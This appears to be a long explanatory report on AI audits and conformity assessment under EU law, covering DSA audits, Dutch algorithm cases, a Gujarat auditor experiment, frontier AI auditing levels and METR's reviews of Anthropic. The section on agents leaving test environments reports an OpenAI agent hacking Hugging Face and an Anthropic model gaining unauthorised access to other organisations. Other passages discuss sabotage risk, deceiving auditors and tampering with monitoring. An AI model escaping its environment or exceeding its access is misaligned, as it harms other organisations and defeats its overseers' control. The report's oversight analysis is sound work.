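The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) a role in supervising AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or that qualify as one. Recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit duties "the first point of entry" for assessing these systems. The AI Office can still investigate them and enforce the AI Act.

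This now matters for more than social media. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and added Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms. ChatGPT's first DSA audit report will probably not appear until late 2027.

A DSA audit and a conformity assessment examine different things. Suppose LinkedIn, which is on the Commission's list, offered employers a system that ranks applicants. A DSA auditor would check whether LinkedIn had assessed and reduced the platform's risks to society. The AI Act also requires evidence about the ranking system itself, such as whether its training data represent the applicants. The recital does not remove the need for a conformity assessment, and recitals explain a law without creating separate duties.

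The recital also bars authorities from using information from supervision under one law to enforce the other unless the company agrees. A confidential finding from a DSA case may therefore be of little help in enforcing the AI Act, though anyone can read the published audit report. Auditors have often checked only procedures or withheld a conclusion, so the Commission would be unwise to treat a positive DSA audit as a sign that the AI inside a platform works properly.

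### The Dutch examination of nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent public body that audits central government, examined nine algorithms in 2022 on its own initiative. It chose them itself, looking for algorithms that were in use and had a substantial effect on citizens, and included both simple and complex ones from different parts of government.

The auditors assessed all nine against the same published framework, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access and backups, and ethics. Six of the nine failed basic requirements. The weaknesses included poor control over how well an algorithm worked and a risk of bias or data leaks. The police, for example, used a system to predict where and when crime was likely but had not checked it for bias.

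That last finding shows only that the police did not know whether their system was biased. An auditor who starts from a list of controls will mostly find missing controls, and someone still has to test whether those gaps have harmed people.

The examination informed outsiders better than most commercial audits do. The Court published which organisations it had examined, what it had tested and the results, and no organisation could withhold a bad result. It also looked at how organisations used their algorithms, which a provider's conformity assessment largely leaves out. The examination was weaker at getting problems fixed, because the Court can recommend changes and publish ministers' replies but cannot order repairs. The Court's 2024 study counted AI systems across government but did not re-examine these nine, so it does not show how many weaknesses the organisations fixed.

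### A student grant algorithm that no one had tested for bias

A later Dutch case, involving the student grants agency DUO, had clearer consequences. DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used an algorithm to help choose which of these students to investigate for fraud. The algorithm gave students a higher risk score if they were younger, attended vocational education or lived close to their parents. Its staff then selected students for further checks, including home visits.

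None of these criteria mentions ethnic origin, and DUO had no data on its students' origins. In 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students lawyers had represented in such cases had a migration background. DUO stopped using the algorithm and commissioned outside investigations. The accounting firm PwC reported in early 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the minister apologised.

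Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, also examined the algorithm. It obtained aggregated figures on students' origins from the national statistics office and compared them with the risk scores. Students with a non-European migration background received high scores more often than students of Dutch origin. The auditors later published their methods and an analysis covering more than 250,000 students. In November 2024, the government announced it would set aside about €61 million to repay and compensate more than 10,000 students.

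Outsiders showed a fault that DUO had missed for a decade, and people got money back. Lawyers and journalists noticed the pattern first, and the audits then provided evidence that the government could not easily dismiss. DUO chose its own auditors, so independent appointment was not essential in this case. Parliament and the press were already watching by then, and a reassuring report without good data would have convinced few people.

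The CV provider could easily make DUO's mistake. It could leave ethnic origin out of its data, conclude that the tool cannot discriminate on that basis, and never compare the results with data from other sources. An auditor who accepted the provider's data as complete would make the same mistake.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and it could hire a different one if it disliked the results.

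Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covers 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them in the new system for two years, while the other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

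- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Technical staff returned to a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit, which is consistent with auditors making up numbers so that factories would pass.

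Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited factories in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the false reports in the old system were probably due to auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

A separate survey at the end found that factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's tendency to save its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its water and electricity, for extreme violations. More honest reports made the worst polluters easier to identify.

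The reform very probably caused the difference in pollution, because a lottery decided which factories changed systems. None of the AI cases has a comparison this good. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements.

In a companion experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly better. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves, because the inspectors had a fair idea of where to look. More checking is therefore not enough. It seems better to assign auditors at random and choose what they examine according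 to risk.

### Who pays, and what else the effective audits had in common

Bond ratings provide further evidence that it matters who pays. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings, while its competitor Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 paper, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* While investors paid Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as with issuers likely to pay high fees.

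This result agrees with the one from Gujarat, although it did not come from an experiment and other things may have changed in 1974. Neither result requires auditors to be corrupt. An auditor who wants next year's contract may resolve every doubtful case in the client's favour without writing anything false.

| Audits | Who chose and paid the auditor | Who rechecked the results | Who could demand a response | What changed |
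|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | The employer or the vendor | Nobody routinely | Nobody, however bad the ratio | No corrections that outsiders could confirm |
| New York's enforcement agency | The state Comptroller, with public money | The state auditors repeated the agency's own checks | The Comptroller, though only through recommendations | Promises of better enforcement |
| Very large platforms | The platform | Nobody routinely | The European Commission, which can fine a platform | Fewer negative conclusions, for unclear reasons |
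| Nine Dutch algorithms | The Court of Audit, with public money | Nobody routinely | Parliament, through the ministers | Public knowledge of the weaknesses |
| Dutch student grants | The agency, under public pressure | A second auditor, with national statistics | Parliament, through the minister | An apology and repayments |
| Gujarat factories | A lottery and a central fund | Technical staff, at random | The regulator, which could close a factory | More honest reports and less pollution |

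The two cases with the clearest results, in Gujarat and at DUO, both had rechecking and someone with the power to act on the findings, but the auditors were chosen in different ways. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, especially when one was already a scandal before the auditors arrived.

Publication seems to help only when someone uses the results. New York required publication, but employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, and people who read a bad report could not demand a fix. In Gujarat, the reports went to the regulator, whose power to punish gave factories a reason to take the reports seriously. Publishing every report in one place would still make it much harder to hide the bad ones.

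A duty to respond to audit findings also doesn't ensure that a company acts on them. X met the DSA's requirement to explain itself but changed nothing on the disputed points. Such a duty is more useful if the audited company must agree beforehand what it will repair, by when, and who will test the repair.

### How far the pollution evidence carries over to AI

The incentives carry over best. The provider of the CV tool wants a favourable report, the auditor wants to be hired again, and a rejected applicant sees neither the test nor the contract. It therefore matters that Ghanem and Al-Bander's highest grade for control over the auditor requires someone other than the provider to appoint and pay the auditor.

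Measurement is a bigger difference. A factory chimney has a legal limit, and two competent people who measure it should get similar numbers. For the CV tool, an auditor first has to decide who counts as a good applicant and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. A second auditor could reach another conclusion even if both are honest. Repeat checks can show whether the auditor ran the tests and copied the scores correctly, but not whether they were the right tests.

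Where the results are numbers, rechecking can be easier for AI than for pollution. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a checker can run a saved application through the same version of the tool again. Suppose an auditor reports 200 test results, of which 20 are wrong, and someone else repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one wrong result is about 89%. An auditor who expects such a check has a strong reason to be careful.

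AI audits may also have a different main problem from the Gujarat audits, where auditors knew how to measure pollution but often reported false numbers. The New York and DSA audits were limited more by missing data, narrow questions and auditors' reluctance to judge. Changing how auditors are paid will not produce data on applicants' ethnic origin. Assigning auditors at random could even make an AI audit worse if the firm chosen had never tested a hiring tool, and few firms may be qualified.

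The regulator in Gujarat had long-established limits and penalties that factories feared, but the AI Act's requirements won't apply to the CV tool until December 2027. Until then, most of the pressure to correct faults has to come from customers and existing discrimination law.

An employer can still borrow parts of the Gujarat system. It could name three firms that have tested hiring tools before and pick one by lot. The provider would pay a fixed fee into a separate account before the work starts. The employer could also ask an experienced recruiter to repeat 20 of the auditor's tests, chosen at random. No controlled study has tried this combination on AI audits, so the employer would be relying on an analogy with Gujarat. At least the provider could not replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one, as X could.

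## How outside experts assess general-purpose models and their developers

The forty-person company that sells the CV-screening tool probably rents the language model behind it from a much larger developer. A fault in that model can affect every product that uses it. But Article 43 requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose AI models as such. If the developer sold its own CV-screening tool, it would have to assess the tool, but not the underlying model. Outside assessment of models therefore fills a gap in the law.

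### What the law requires of model developers

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers must document their general-purpose models and give companies that build on them the information they need. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer of such a model must:

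- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Article 55 lets the developer do all of this itself, and nobody outside the company has to approve the model before its release.

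The Commission can intervene later. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures available to the Commission since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a notified body, the Commission decides when to evaluate a model, and it issues no certificate if it finds nothing wrong.

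### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with duties under Article 55.

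The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators. A developer does not need them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply, judged partly by comparable benchmark results. It is also excused if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must have started looking early and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable, but it weakens the duty most when evaluators are scarce.

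Article 55 lets developers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only compliance with such a standard gives them a presumption of conformity. *Frontier AI Auditing* overstates the Code's legal effect when it says that complying with the Code gives this presumption. Companies that have not signed the Code, which in January 2026 included Meta and the Chinese developers, must show by other means that they comply.

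### When agents left their test environments

The Commission's new powers were soon tested. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

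According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to tests of a model before it is put on the market. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission could do little about a model until it was on the market, even though a test can harm other companies before then. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so whether the Act applies may depend largely on how the Commission classifies a test that was supposed to stay inside a laboratory but did not.

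On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could begin that month.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and looked mostly at one week in July. Two of them worked at METR, the evaluation organisation that had reviewed Anthropic's analysis of sabotage risk in 2025, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

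OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Redwood Research took no payment. But it did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the investigation's scope. The investigation therefore provides a second account of the agents' behaviour but does not confirm OpenAI's.

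### A proposal to audit the whole company

Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors proposed a more regular system in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. "Frontier" developers are companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best available. The paper wants independent auditors to examine them with secure access to confidential information, and it lists four kinds of risk:

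- Misuse, such as criminals using a model for fraud or cyberattacks.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or its users' data.
- Harmful effects on people who use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

For each kind, the auditor would verify what the company claims, for example that it blocks certain requests. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. This second task matters because a company could make only modest claims and meet all of them.

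The paper argues for examining the whole company mainly because an audit can be right about one product and still mislead people about the developer. The auditor might test the best-known chatbot while the developer's staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. The company might change a filter the day after the test. Two components that are each safe alone could cause harm together. The public product could be well protected while the files containing the model are poorly secured.

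Suppose a developer runs twelve versions of a model, and one of them lacks an important safeguard. An auditor who tests three versions chosen at random has a 25% chance of testing the faulty one. If the company picks the three, the chance may be lower. The auditor therefore needs to know which versions exist, what computing hardware the company has and how it is used, and who can approve an exception to the safety rules.

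### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Access and time | Example of a conclusion | What could still go unnoticed | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions and some internal information, for weeks or a few months | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Auditors had already tried it |
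| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internal workings, safety documents and staff interviews, for at least several months | The company's own tests give the same results when the auditor repeats them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | All models, relevant staff and decisions, for several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
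| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

In practice, the first two levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, while at AAL-2 the auditor bases the conclusion mainly on evidence they gathered but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the two highest levels are meant to detect such deception.

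The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require an auditor to show that nothing important is missing from the evidence, which is much harder than checking the evidence the company provides.

One possible way to check for hidden training runs is to compare a developer's computing capacity with its records of use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and its records account for 95% of them. The missing 150,000 chip-days could run 5,000 chips all month on an undisclosed project. The gap may come from idle chips and poor records, but the auditor cannot rule out a hidden training run. The calculation also fails if the company has undeclared chips.

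Cost estimates are very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

### Who would pay and supervise the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out rules to keep auditors independent. The lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, and the fee should not depend on the result. Audit firms should keep audits separate from consultancy, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should observe a cooling-off period.

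Firms should also avoid depending on a single client. In other professions, the warning level is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. Staying below that would be hard here because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that worked only for five of them would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. The paper suggests that the limit may have to be higher, or that firms could take on other work too.

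The paper also proposes moving away from payment by the audited company, which is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat's factories. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or an industry levy. The paper does not choose between these options, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, it would require someone other than the developer to pay.

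A separate body would supervise the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would set standards, subject to government approval, and inspect audits. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of firms that did poor work. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for the industry to control the body.

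Under the proposal, if a developer refuses access to evidence without a good reason, the auditor should also count the refusal against the developer. This is stricter than the approach in several Digital Services Act audits, where auditors reached no conclusion on the disputed duties.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports assessing the risks of its own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's October 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits, although three of the paper's authors worked at METR. In that review, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions, so it could tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable, and it found that they were.

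Some reviews led Anthropic to revise its reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version in line with the second. In May, METR (2026) followed a similar process for a section on the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public evidence, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

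These revisions concern Anthropic's written case that its models are safe enough, and do not show that it changed a model or a safeguard. Government testing provides better evidence of such changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems before release, and that developers then addressed them.

METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can still require some redactions but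 cannot veto publication.

The first results came out three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outside assessors should be able to publish this kind of disagreement, because a company has an obvious interest in deciding that it has not reached its own threshold.

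Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

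In an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) learned far less than the later team but could tell the public a larger share of what they had learned. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it redacted nothing.

The access in the later assessment seems to go beyond assurance level AAL-1. But AAL-2 also requires months of work and a broader look at the company, and this assessment covered only one kind of risk. METR's account of what it saw and what it had to leave out matters more than the assessment's level.

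### Leaks and the shortage of assessors

Auditors with deep access could leak a developer's secrets or become a target for thieves. METR had two near-misses in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In the other, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information and has since spent more on security.

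*Frontier AI Auditing* answers that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers. A developer can also divide its most sensitive material among several auditors and make them liable for leaks. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but cannot remove it. They also slow the audit, and an auditor who sees only one part of the evidence may miss a problem that involves several parts.

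The shortage of people is harder to deal with. The paper estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR. The six people at Anthropic would have been between 12% and 29% of METR's staff. If four other developers also wanted six-person teams, METR would need 30 people for the five teams.

The proposed solution is to train academics, accredit auditors at several skill levels, and let large audit firms work with small specialist ones. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. A sudden legal requirement for audits could still produce many weak ones before enough people had the skills to do them well. The paper acknowledges this danger and recommends regular public reports on how many audits the available firms can carry out properly.

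### Can an evaluator inside the company stay independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

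Rules on shareholdings, cooling-off periods and conflicts of interest partly address this problem. Anthropic's criteria, for example, exclude evaluators who hold its shares. Friendships are harder to regulate in such a small field, and the paper allows recent employees of a developer to help with narrow technical tasks because there may be nobody else. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that it is willing to contradict the company. The evidence is weak because METR agreed that the risk was low, so the disagreement probably did Anthropic little harm.

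The objection about evaluators' authority is more serious. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. A law requiring developers to admit outside evaluators could partly answer the objection, because access would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

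### The danger of false comfort

An audit can also make people feel safer than they should. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes further than the science supports. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove wrong. Cotra does such assessments at METR, but the essay gives a personal view.

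*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes much of this, describing companies' claims about their safeguards as often vague and warning that fixed criteria can turn an audit into box-ticking. It recommends that every report state the assurance level, assumptions and exclusions, and that a conclusion lapse when the system changes. These measures help a careful reader see what the auditor left untested, but they don't resolve questions that nobody yet knows how to test. An auditor should decline to give a conclusion on those questions, even at AAL-3.

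### What a company that rents a model can use

An assessment like METR's has limited value for the CV provider, because whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is irrelevant to how a model assesses a warehouse worker's CV. The paper's four kinds of risk could include harm from a biased ranking, but the paper concentrates on faults that could cause large-scale harm and does not cover audits of companies that only build on someone else's model.

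The paper also claims that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. That seems too strong for the CV tool. An auditor can compare the scores of real applicants without knowing how the developer trained the model. The claim is more convincing for security, because the CV provider cannot check for itself whether an attacker has tampered with a model on the developer's servers.

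The provider should therefore read an outside report mainly for what the provider can't test itself. It should ask which version the assessor examined, whether customers get the same version, and whether the assessor looked at how the developer protects customers' data. If the report covers only cyberattacks and automated research, the provider still has no outside evidence about its applicants' privacy.

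## How to decide whether an extra assessment is worth its cost

An outside audit of the CV-screening tool could easily cost €60,000. It is worth that price if a serious fault is likely and costly enough, the auditor would find something the earlier checks missed, and somebody would then fix it. Some companies won't meet these conditions and should not buy an extra assessment.

### Five questions to answer in order

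1. Which procedure does the law require? The company first confirms whether it is a provider or a deployer, whether the system is high-risk, and which assessment applies. If the law requires a notified body, a voluntary audit cannot replace it.
2. What does that procedure leave unexamined? A useful answer is specific, such as "nobody has tested the tool on warehouse applicants". A general worry that self-assessment is weak gives an auditor nothing to test.
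3. How much harm could a missed fault do? The company should estimate its own losses and the harm to other people separately, because its budget will reflect only the first.
4. Who has to be convinced? The company's own managers may accept an internal finding. A customer or a works council may want someone independent, and the company should ask them beforehand what kind of report they would accept.
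5. What is the cheapest check that fills the gap and convinces those people?

A company that starts with the last question may buy a certificate before deciding what to use it for. *AI assessments*, a paper by the accounting firm EY and two accountancy bodies, groups the options into governance, conformity and performance assessments. A company worried about low scores for warehouse applicants needs a performance assessment, since a governance assessment would mainly show who was responsible for noticing them.

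| Choice | Circumstances that favour it | Circumstances that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No further review | A fault would be cheap, easy to notice and easy to reverse, or the company has a backlog of known faults to fix first | People outside the company would suffer harm that they cannot detect |
| Internal audit | The gap concerns how staff use the system, and mainly the board needs the answer | The company has no independent auditors, or outsiders must rely on the result |
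| Outside audit | A missed fault would be costly, the auditor brings different data or skills, and someone can insist on repairs | The auditor would repeat existing tests, or the client could suppress the findings |
| Certification | Many customers ask the same questions about how the company manages AI | The open question is whether a particular product works |

### What the assessments cost

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the Commission estimates the added cost of complying with the Act at €23,850 to €40,400 per system, but does not identify the Commission document. According to Mills, the range applies to systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules, so the CV provider would probably pay more. The provider must pay for compliance with or without an audit, so only the audit's additional cost should affect whether it commissions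 one.

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the law took its final form, estimated that a notified body's assessment of one AI system would cost the provider €23,000. The notified body would charge €18,200 of that, for 16 hours of document review and 19 hours of testing at €400 an hour, plus 14 hours of auditing at €300. The provider would spend the other €4,800 on 150 hours of paperwork at €32 an hour. Most experts at a workshop thought that wage too low for AI specialists, and at €80 an hour the paperwork would cost €12,000. For a system inside a product that already needs an assessment, the total would be €16,800.

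The employer's 20-day private audit would take 160 hours, so at the same hourly rates it would cost roughly €48,000 to €64,000. A narrower job costs less. Standard Intelligence, a vendor in this market, prices an independent fairness evaluation at €10,000 to €30,000 per system, which would buy 25 to 100 hours at those rates. If the employer's own auditors did the 160 hours at €60 an hour, the audit would cost €9,600, not counting the value of any other work they had to put off.

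For ISO/IEC 42001, the consultancy Elevate Consult reports initial audit fees of $7,000 to $20,000 for companies with up to 50 staff, and says the certifier Schellman charges $20,000 to $40,000 in the first year. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* puts certifiers' fees at $5,000 to $25,000 and the whole first certification, including preparation, at $15,000 to $60,000 for most small and mid-sized organisations. Elevate Consult and CertPro both sell services in this market, but their figures for small firms look plausible. The Commission's study assumes €1,550 a day for auditing a quality management system, so the 8.5 auditor days that the CV provider would need would cost about €13,200.

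Budgets need a wide margin while most of the technical standards are missing. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that compliance and verification cost about 34% more without these standards. This figure comes from a survey in which 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80% and about 27% expected 20–50%. The average is 34% if the remaining 40%, who gave no figure, are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises it to about 57%.

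### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose the CV tool has a 15% chance of having a serious fault, which would cost the company commissioning the review €5 million if left unfixed. Each reviewer misses such a fault 40% of the time, and the company fixes 80% of the faults that reviewers find. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

Without any review, the expected loss is 0.15 × €5 million = €750,000. An internal review has a 60% chance of finding the fault, so it saves

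0.15 × 0.6 × 0.8 × €5,000,000 = €360,000

and leaves an expected loss of €390,000. An outside auditor who comes next adds value only by finding what the internal reviewers missed. If their misses are independent, the chance that the internal reviewers miss the fault and the outside auditor finds it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the outside audit is worth

0.15 × 0.24 × 0.8 × €5,000,000 = €144,000

By the formula for correlated misses, this chance falls to 0.12 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.024 at 0.9.

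| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Value of the outside audit | Value after a €60,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €144,000 | €84,000 |
| 0.5 | €72,000 | €12,000 |
| 0.9 | €14,400 | −€45,600 |

The audit breaks even at a correlation of about 0.58. Nobody can measure the correlation that precisely, but a buyer can usually tell whether an auditor plans to use new data and different methods or to rerun the provider's tests.

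Small changes in the assumptions would erase the €12,000 gain in the middle row. The audit's value falls to €57,600, less than its fee, if either the chance of a serious fault is 12% instead of 15% or the fault would cost €4 million instead of €5 million. If the company fixes only half of what reviewers find, the value falls to €45,000. A company with a poor record of acting on reports should therefore improve that record before paying for another audit.

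The sum also leaves out the cost of the staff time an audit takes and of investigating false alarms. It omits a benefit too, namely any business the audit helps the provider win. If a report raises the provider's chance of winning a contract worth €200,000 in profit by 30 percentage points, it adds €60,000 in expected profit, even if the auditor finds nothing.

It also omits the harm to applicants. Suppose the fault keeps 200 qualified people a year from an interview, one in ten of them would have got the job, and each of those loses three months' pay at €2,500 a month. The total loss is €150,000 a year. Part of this is a transfer, because other applicants got those jobs, but if the tool discriminates, the transfer is itself unjust. The €150,000 also excludes the distress of repeated rejection and the harm to people who give up applying or who apply to the provider's other customers.

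A small provider may not bear its own share of the €5 million. If its owners can lose at most €1 million before the company goes bankrupt, the outside audit is worth €14,400 to them at a correlation of 0.5, although it would prevent €72,000 of total expected losses. Customers therefore have a good reason to pay part of the fee.

### Three organisations

The forty-person CV provider uses internal control and needs to convince large employers. Its main gap is that nobody has tested the tool on applicants unlike those in its own data. The best option is probably a narrow outside test on warehouse applications, with the cost shared among customers who would otherwise each ask for their own test. Three customers paying €10,000 each could cover a fairness evaluation at the top of the price range. The provider should consider certification if several tenders give credit for it. A full €60,000 audit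 would cost 1.2% of a €5 million annual turnover and would be hard to justify while known faults remain unfixed.

The large employer does not carry out the tool's conformity assessment, but it will have duties as a deployer. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires it to assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and tell applicants and workers' representatives that it is being used. Internal audit can check most of this and compare rankings with interview lists at little cost. An outside audit of the scores is a sensible next step if that comparison reveals a gap nobody can explain, or if the works council will not accept the company's word. The law requires the employer to keep the tool's logs for only six months, unless their purpose or another law requires longer. If the employer wants an audit that covers a full year, it must arrange in advance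 to keep the necessary records, within data protection law.

The third company makes furniture and uses AI to forecast how much packaging it will need. Its system falls outside the high-risk categories, so the Act requires no conformity assessment. If a bad forecast would cost €50,000 and the other numbers stay the same, an internal review is worth €3,600, and a second review, at a correlation of 0.5, is worth only €720. For the internal review, an employee could spend a few days comparing past forecasts with the packaging the factory used. The company should do no further assessment.

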